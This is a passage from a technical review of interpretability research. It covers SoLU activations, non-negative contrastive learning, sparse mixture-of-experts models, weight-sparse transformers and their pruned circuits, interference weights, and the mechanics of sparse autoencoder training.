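The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors features that belong to one neuron, because a feature spread over many loses most of its strength.

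With this change alone, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra layer normalisation (subtracting the mean of the activations and dividing by their standard deviation) after the SoLU recovered almost all of the lost performance in models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading around 20 text snippets without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons met this standard in the ordinary version and about 60 percent with SoLU. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions,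 so SoLU does not account for the whole gain.

The normalisation also provides a way around the SoLU. Consider two inputs that use the same pair of neurons, one weakly and one strongly:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The normalisation after SoLU therefore restores a spread-out pattern that SoLU has made small to full strength, provided no dominant neuron is active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models had two tiers of features, one readable in single neurons and the other hidden in small activations. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the normalisation than before it.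 The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result is what one would expect if superposition continued in the small activations. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that they had seen all the features.

Elhage and colleagues also became more pessimistic later about their measure, because the strongest activations show only what a neuron means when it is strongly active. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, calls SoLU transformers uncommon.

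### Non-negative contrastive learning

In some networks, individual units have no reason to mean anything, because the training loss would be the same if one mixed them all together. Contrastive learning is an example. It trains a network f on unlabelled images by making two altered versions of one image, x and x⁺, and comparing them with an unrelated image x⁻. One form of the loss is

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

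where E is an average over the data. The first term rewards similar representations for versions of the same image, and the second penalises any similarity between unrelated ones.

The representations appear in this loss only through their dot products. If a rotation R turns all of them, then

(Rf(x))·(Rf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀR f(x′) = f(x)·f(x′)

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The loss therefore stays the same. Suppose a network represents every cat as (1, 0) and every dog as (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for cats and (−0.71, 0.71) for dogs, which is just as good a solution. The second unit now has the same value for both animals, though, and training has no preference between the two versions.

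Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, keep the loss but use a ReLU at the end of the network to prevent negative activations. The rotated code for dogs breaks this rule, as does every other rotation of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the only change still possible is swapping the two units. The rule also leads to sparsity, because two lists without negative numbers have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active in both. Pushing unrelated images apart therefore forces them onto different units.

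The solution is provably unique, up to reordering and rescaling the units, if the data fall into hidden classes and each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. The proof also assumes that the two versions of an image are independent draws from one class.

In practice, about 90 percent of the units were zero for any one image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The images that activated a unit also came from the same class more often, though this measure can underrate units that detect features shared by several classes, such as grass behind both horses and dogs. On a score of how much information a unit carries that the others lack, the ten best units improved from 0.79 to 5.93, but the average over all units barely changed (0.47 and 0.48), so the clear gain was in a minority of units. Some units were dead, 86 out of 512 in one case.

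A simple classifier trained on the sparse representations scored 69.4 percent on a 100-class set of photographs, compared with 68.7 percent for the ordinary method. Accuracy on altered images also rose slightly.

### Language models built to be read

Yang's group tested the case for wide, sparse layers on small language models that learned chess from written game records. They chose chess because the board position provides a list of known features. To compute a coverage score, they found the single unit that best detects each fact about the board, then averaged how well these units did. Wider layers scored higher, and sparser activations usually did too, although the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

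Wide layers take a lot of computation, which a mixture of experts reduces. It divides a feedforward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mathematically, this is one very wide layer in which the units of all unselected experts are zero. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy models of this kind were more monosemantic than dense ones at a comparable loss, but it used artificial data and left open whether this carries over to large transformers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) suggests that whole experts in ordinary language models become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser, though it does not claim that each expert has only one meaning.

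The chess study's own model, MoE-X, promotes sparsity further in two ways. Its experts use ReLUs, which cut the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166. Its router uses the weights to estimate which experts would have the fewest active units, and selects those. The table compares MoE-X with models that use the same number of parameters per token. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the units together.

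| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from using experts at all. In dense models, ReLU and SoLU both scored below GELU, so sparser activation functions alone did not make chess features easier to find. The SoLU result is a particular problem for the case for sparse activations, because the models were scored against a list of known features rather than by quick human impressions.

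The small MoE-X predicted ordinary text better than a dense GPT-2 (perplexity 19.42 against 22.83) but worse than a model with ordinary experts (18.36), though it used 180 million parameters per token to GPT-2's 124 million. To test interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each unit and then predicted which passages would activate it. Yang and colleagues drew these passages evenly from weak to strong activations, which avoids the weakness of the SoLU test. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, and a medium-sized MoE-X did better, perhaps partly because of its size.

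A more direct approach puts k-winner layers into the main path of a transformer. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 activations in every layer except the last two, phasing in the restriction over the first fifth of training. They did this because when a sparse autoencoder has no unit for a concept, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it. Building sparsity into the model avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't require a separate autoencoder.

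The entropy of a neuron's activity over the vocabulary measures how widely that activity is spread. It was between 6 and 7 throughout the sparse layers, and above 9 in the early layers of the ordinary model. This is roughly the difference between responding evenly to several hundred tokens and to more than 10,000. However, forcing a neuron to zero on most inputs tends to lower its entropy whatever the neuron represents, so low entropy is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

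Performance worsened substantially. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy fell from 64.1 to 32.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 37.5 to 27.9 percent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text and where guessing would give 25 percent. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy as largely on par. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which greater monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity.

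Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, argue that choosing few experts isn't enough if they all write to the same output coordinates. In a standard mixture, each expert adds to every coordinate of the layer's output, so two specialised experts can still overwrite each other. In their model, MoWE, each of 768 experts reads the whole input but writes only to its own single output coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token.

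For each coordinate, a language model wrote a description from the 20 passages that activated it most, then rated from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted the next 20. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate. The readability score is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the rating of the right description and q is the rating of the borrowed one. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the coordinates and on sparse autoencoders trained on the same outputs.

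| Model | Loss | Own coordinates | Rotated | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | not tested |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

The rotation is a good control. In the dense and standard models, the actual coordinates were no more readable than random directions, as one would expect if nothing ties features to the coordinates. In MoWE, they were clearly more readable. The right descriptions fit no better in MoWE (r = 0.60) than with standard experts (r = 0.63), but q was lower (0.16 against 0.50). MoWE's descriptions were therefore more specific but no more accurate. The test again used only the strongest activations, and it covered one trained model of each type.

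At the same computation per token, MoWE has a slightly lower loss than the dense model but stores more than twice as many parameters. Its perplexity is about 22 percent higher than that of standard experts, which used 3 percent more computation. Readable coordinates also don't make a prediction simple to explain, because each token activates 722 of them across the 19 layers. Mankash and colleagues traced four coordinates that supported the word "degrees" after "A right angle is 90", and setting all four to zero lowered the word's probability only from 0.715 to 0.670.

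The smallest possible expert is a single neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built layers that select eight neurons at a time from a very large pool, in several parallel channels. The selection is the only nonlinear step, so once it is known, the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, which is much easier to analyse. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, perplexity was competitive with that of dense and expert-based models at equal training computation.

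Schug tested interpretability on a much smaller scale, using a four-layer model trained on children's stories. He took the pattern of selected neurons for a token and looked for the most similar patterns in other stories. The pattern for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the pattern for "Max" resembled those for other names, but the nearest matches for "wore" were distant and had no apparent connection to it. Because this method compares whole patterns, it can work even if single neurons have no meaning of their own, so it doesn't show that single neurons are interpretable.

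## Sparse weights and small circuits

To find out why a unit is active, a person has to trace its incoming connections, which is practical only if there are few of them. Sparse activations alone don't reduce the number of connections, so researchers have also tried setting most of a model's weights to zero.

### Pruning ordinary networks

The way to get sparse weights that takes the least compute is to prune a trained network, removing the weights that seem to matter least and usually training the rest a little longer. Pruning can remove about 90 percent of an image classifier's weights without making it less accurate.

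Early results on interpretability were less encouraging. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites two studies, Frankle and Bau (2019) and von Rad and Seuffert (2024), which found that pruning image classifiers did not make their individual units easier to interpret. But Filan and colleagues found that pruning made some simple networks more modular, meaning that their neurons formed groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections to neurons outside it.

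An informal early experiment on a small digit classifier suggests why having fewer weights may not make a network easier to understand. With 539 weights left, 2 percent of the original number, the network still classified 90.5 percent of digits correctly, but a diagram of every remaining connection was hard to follow beyond the first layer. A second version kept the whole first layer and pruned only the later ones. It had 95 percent of its original weights, yet its diagram was much clearer, because all the weights of a first-layer unit can be shown as a single picture.

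### Training with a limit on connections

Pruning takes weights out of a computation that the network developed without any limit on connections. In Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI imposed the limit during training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest of these only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. Each training step works as follows:

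1. Update all the weights with a standard optimiser.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the number of entries to keep, until it reaches its target halfway through training.

A weight at zero can come back if a later update makes it large enough.

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its output to this list, and each position in the list is called a channel. In a dense model, every neuron reads every channel, so the model can spread a concept over hundreds of channels without needing extra connections. If a neuron can read only a few channels, spreading a concept uses up scarce connections, so training favours keeping it in one channel.

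Besides making the weights sparse, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points inside the layers. They found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

### Measuring the smallest circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's units and connections said to carry out one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a piece of Python code can continue in one of two ways. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to determine whether a variable is a set or a string.

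Their pruning method looks for the smallest circuit that can do a task. It leaves the weights alone and decides only which nodes to keep. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The algorithm then adjusts the τᵢ to minimise

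task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much weight a small circuit gets. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The same nodes stay on for all examples of a task and all tokens.

The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The measure of interpretability is the number of edges, or nonzero weights between nodes, in the resulting circuit, averaged over the tasks. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

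At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

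Part of the 16-fold difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. If 20 neurons each take input from the same 20 channels, a dense model has 400 edges between them, however simple the computation is. A sparse model might have 40 edges between the same nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but a person does not necessarily have 16 times fewer units to understand.

### Closing a string

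The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which is part of an attention layer. In the head, the current token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
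2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value to the last token, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls these connections sufficient and necessary because the circuit works on its own and the model fails without it. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this task. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning across all the training text.

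### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates the depth by averaging:

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head attends about equally to all tokens, so it outputs the detector's average over the text so far.
3. A second head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

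Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model is right in both cases. If the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05, and the model wrongly predicts a single closing bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error.

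Gao and colleagues tried both and got the errors they expected. The complete model, not just the pruned circuit, made the error on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. These correct predictions are stronger evidence than a small circuit or a neat description, because they cover cases the explanation was not fitted to. The dense models' error suggests that they also average, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists.

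The full circuit is more complicated than these three steps. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly explain the computation in the third, which tracks a variable's type.

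### Cost and existing models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On one common chip, the hardware that multiplies dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

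Gao and colleagues also could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both the cost and the limit on size as open problems in November 2026.

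To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with a "bridge" before each attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has two maps, one that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that these translations are accurate, and so that hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, give the same predictions as the dense model.

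To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel that encodes the type of mark to its value for a single mark. They translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models and channels chosen by hand. They show that the dense model represents these properties in a way that affects its output, but not that it follows the same steps as the sparse model.

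Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix W of a dense model by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs, set by A, and write to a few outputs, set by B. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training the sparse model took 2.9 billion. They also replaced a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model and again found circuits with fewer edges than other methods did.

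In Yan and colleagues' sparse-trained model, ablating the circuit found for a task did little or no harm on two of four tasks, so the circuit was not necessary for those two. They trained this model without activation sparsity and chose its nodes by a simpler ranking, so the result may not apply to the OpenAI models. They also warn against assuming that their units are independent or monosemantic.

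Making an existing model sparser can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that reduces the number of links between tokens in a model's attention layers. In GPT-2, the most important heads and links before and after this training overlapped only partly, though more than chance would predict. The new circuits are therefore unreliable evidence of how the original model worked, but this is not a problem for someone who plans to use the new model.

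### Circuits that pruning invents

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests showed that they could misrepresent what the full model does.

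One test compared a real task with a nonsense version of it. In the real task, the model read a sentence containing a name and had to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes.

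This is possible because choosing which nodes to ablate is a kind of training. A model has thousands of nodes, many of which push the output in opposite directions. The algorithm can produce a behaviour that the full model never shows by removing the right ones.

Pruning also changed what some nodes did. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation at the last token depended on whether the first person mentioned in the sentence was a man or a woman, but in the full model it did not. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head that picked out the name in the sentence in the full model attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit.

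The circuits failed most clearly on new examples. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. That shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. In such cases, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences.

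Normalisation causes part of the problem, as in the SoLU models. Removing nodes shrinks the total activation, so normalisation amplifies the rest, and a few nodes can have an effect that normally takes many. When the researcher held the scaling at its values in the full model, circuits became much larger. These circuits also handled the new sentences better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

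These experiments set ablated nodes to zero instead of their mean because that gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Because the original OpenAI procedure used mean ablation, the results don't show how often it goes wrong. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. They found that a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts, was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

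These results cast doubt on the pruning method, but not on training with sparse weights. The 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on the pruning, so it is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a method that can't produce spurious circuits. One suggestion is to ablate random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the algorithm can't rely on one convenient combination. The bracket-counting prediction is better supported because the error appeared in the complete model.

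### Better controls on pruned networks

Zhang compared ordinary vision transformers before and after pruning, using stricter controls. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about one class of image, including its mistakes. Zhang also limited the amplification by normalisation and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

| Weights removed | Modularity score | Circuit size (% of all nodes) |
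|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8 |

The pruned models were more modular, and their circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as those of the dense model, but slightly more nodes. Without the limit on amplification, the circuits would have looked smaller. Another test suggests that the circuits identify weights that matter for each class's predictions. Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without retraining, then restored only the missing weights inside each class's original circuit. This undid 93 percent of the damage to the predictions for those classes, while restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42 percent.

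Zhang's explanation is that training with sparse weights can reorganise a computation, while pruning only removes parts of an existing one. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

Sparse weights may not be necessary for smaller circuits. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) limited the number of active units only during training. The models scored better on several measures of interpretability, including one based on circuits, even though the sum of the absolute values of their weights went up.

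### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse training without looking for circuits. They asked whether a short description is enough to predict when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. They set the weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might describe those places. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

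To score a description, they put the weight back only where the description applies and measured how much of the lost performance returned:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They did the same for the places where the description does not apply, which gives a second number, called the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

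Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves 0.00004 of that rise, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A description that covers a random half of the text scores about 0.5. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and rejected descriptions that covered more than half the text.

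The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new text samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model, code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

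The two story models, which come from the replication, offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Under the strictest test, the sparse model had about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a conference version of the study, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These match the results of the single test on new text.

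These results support sparse training without relying on the pruning method. Still, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that includes all the zero weights. Individual weights also tend to have larger effects in sparse models, which makes them easier to describe, but the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size.

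Some weights may fail because their descriptions are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the program could check only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also check the previous eight tokens. The method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. It can still reveal details that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the OpenAI model seemed to just detect numbers, but its nine input weights had different roles, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

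### Interference weights

In a dense model, some connections may do nothing useful, because superposition affects connections as well as activations. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, there would be a link from feature A to feature B even if the two were unrelated. Researchers call such links interference weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer. They calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other feature and possible output. These effects are called virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately, and they result from multiplying its actual weight matrices. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights.

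When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the last input token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when one removes the connection, and it is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, which they estimate as

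½ · average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the connection adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. If a connection adds 2 to the score of one token, the result is 0.5 when that token's probability is 0.5, and about 0.002 when it is 0.001. The link from "IN" to "utions" can therefore be large and do little harm, because other parts of the model already make "utions" very unlikely.

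The size of a virtual weight poorly predicted whether it helped. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but the middle of the range mixed helpful and harmful weights. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1.

The remaining 15 percent come to about 50 million connections, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 48 percent of virtual weights lowered the loss on average, so identifying the harmful ones more accurately wouldn't make the model sparse. Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units, and that describing the same computation with different features might take far fewer connections.

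## How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers new units for describing a trained model without changing the model. This avoids the performance loss that often comes with building sparsity into a model. However, the new units describe a reconstruction of the model's activations, which may leave out something the model uses.

### The method step by step

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Each token gives one list of numbers, x.
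2. Multiply x by a matrix of encoder weights W and add a bias b. This gives every latent a score.
3. Set negative scores to zero with a ReLU, or use a stricter rule that leaves fewer latents active.
4. Rebuild x by adding up the directions in the dictionary, each multiplied by the activation of its latent.
5. Adjust the encoder and the dictionary to make the reconstruction more accurate and the latents sparser.

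In the basic version, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in detail, the equations are

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here z is the list of latent activations, dᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i, and b′ is a second bias. The last term is the L1 norm of z because no activation can be negative. Without this term, a ReLU would leave many small positive activations.

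The number of latents m is usually much larger than the length of x. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents autoencoders trained for Alibaba's Qwen language models. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, the autoencoders have about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active for each token.

The loss is nearly the same as in Olshausen and Field's vision model, but they searched for the best coefficients separately for each image patch. That search would take too long for the billions of activations from a language model, so the encoder replaces it with a single calculation for each activation.

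### What the L1 penalty does

The earlier example of three arrows in a plane shows why squared error alone can't determine which latents should be active. The arrows A, B and C have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so A + B + C = 0. Suppose the dictionary consists of these three directions and the activation is 0.8A. The latent values (0.8 + c, c, c) then give

(0.8 + c)A + cB + cC = 0.8A + c(A + B + C) = 0.8A

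The reconstruction is exact for every c of at least zero. For example, the values (1.3, 0.5, 0.5), where c = 0.5, give the same reconstruction as (0.8, 0, 0), where c = 0. But the L1 penalty is 0.8 + 3c, so it is 2.3 when c = 0.5 and 0.8 when c = 0. Minimizing the penalty therefore gives c = 0, so that only the latent for A is active.

This is a guess that relies on features being rare. If the model had represented A at 1.3 and B and C each at 0.5, the activation would be the same, and the autoencoder would still report only A.

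The penalty also shrinks the remaining latent, as it does in the networks trained with an L1 penalty described earlier. With λ = 0.2 and a latent value of a, the loss is

(0.8 − a)² + 0.2a

The slope of the loss is −2(0.8 − a) + 0.2, which is zero at a = 0.7. The loss is 0.15 there and 0.16 at the correct value of 0.8. With this loss, the penalty shrinks any feature that stays active by half the penalty weight, or 0.1.

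An autoencoder can also lower its L1 penalty without using fewer latents, by making its dictionary directions longer. If direction A becomes 2A, a latent value of 0.4 rebuilds the activation as perfectly as 0.8 did before, with half the penalty. The usual remedy is to keep every dictionary direction at length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another, which is to multiply each latent by the length of its direction when calculating the penalty.

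A penalty on L0, the number of active latents, would prevent both problems. It is harder to train with because an active latent adds 1 to the count whether its value is 0.8 or 0.01, so small changes in that value don't affect the penalty and the gradient is zero.

### When one encoding step isn't enough

So far, the example has assumed that the encoder finds the best latent values. If the encoder weights are the arrows themselves, A + B comes out at half its proper strength, as in the earlier table. Different weights can fix this case but make others worse. No one set of encoder weights recovers every feature on its own and every pair at full strength.

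The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* instead takes several steps, using matching pursuit. It selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts what that latent explains, and repeats with the remainder. For A + B, it first gives A a value of 0.5 and then B a value of 0.75. Two more steps raise A to 0.88 and B to 0.94, and both values approach 1 with further steps. Each step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so users can add steps later without retraining. Matching pursuit takes more computation per token than a single encoding step.

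*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, cautions that finding more accurate latent values doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right features. An encoder can be inaccurate with a good dictionary or excellent with a poor one.

### Training in practice

Many latents can end up dead (always at zero) or nearly so. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such latents make up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned autoencoder. A dead latent gets no gradient from a ReLU, so it tends to stay dead. One remedy is to restart dead latents on activations that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Another is to add a small loss term that trains the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gives these dead latents a gradient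 again. With this second method, almost all of the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders had a negligible number of dead latents.

Larger dictionaries need more training text. Shu and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with a million. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the total for a deep model is many times higher.

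Researchers measure the quality of a reconstruction by its explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that it captures, and by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. These measures can disagree because a small part of the activation can still matter for predicting the next word. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders for the residual stream harmed the model's predictions more than autoencoders for attention or feedforward layers did, although all three had similar explained variance.

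McDougall's team therefore finished training a few autoencoders with a short round that added a second term to the loss. This term compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, so the training favours latents that affect the output.

### Choosing which latents stay active

Several newer types of autoencoder replace the L1 penalty with another way of limiting how many latents are active. The table shows how the L1 version and the newer types would treat the same scores for four latents on two tokens. The L1 row assumes that training has lowered every score by 0.1.

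| Method | Token 1 (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) | Token 2 (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |

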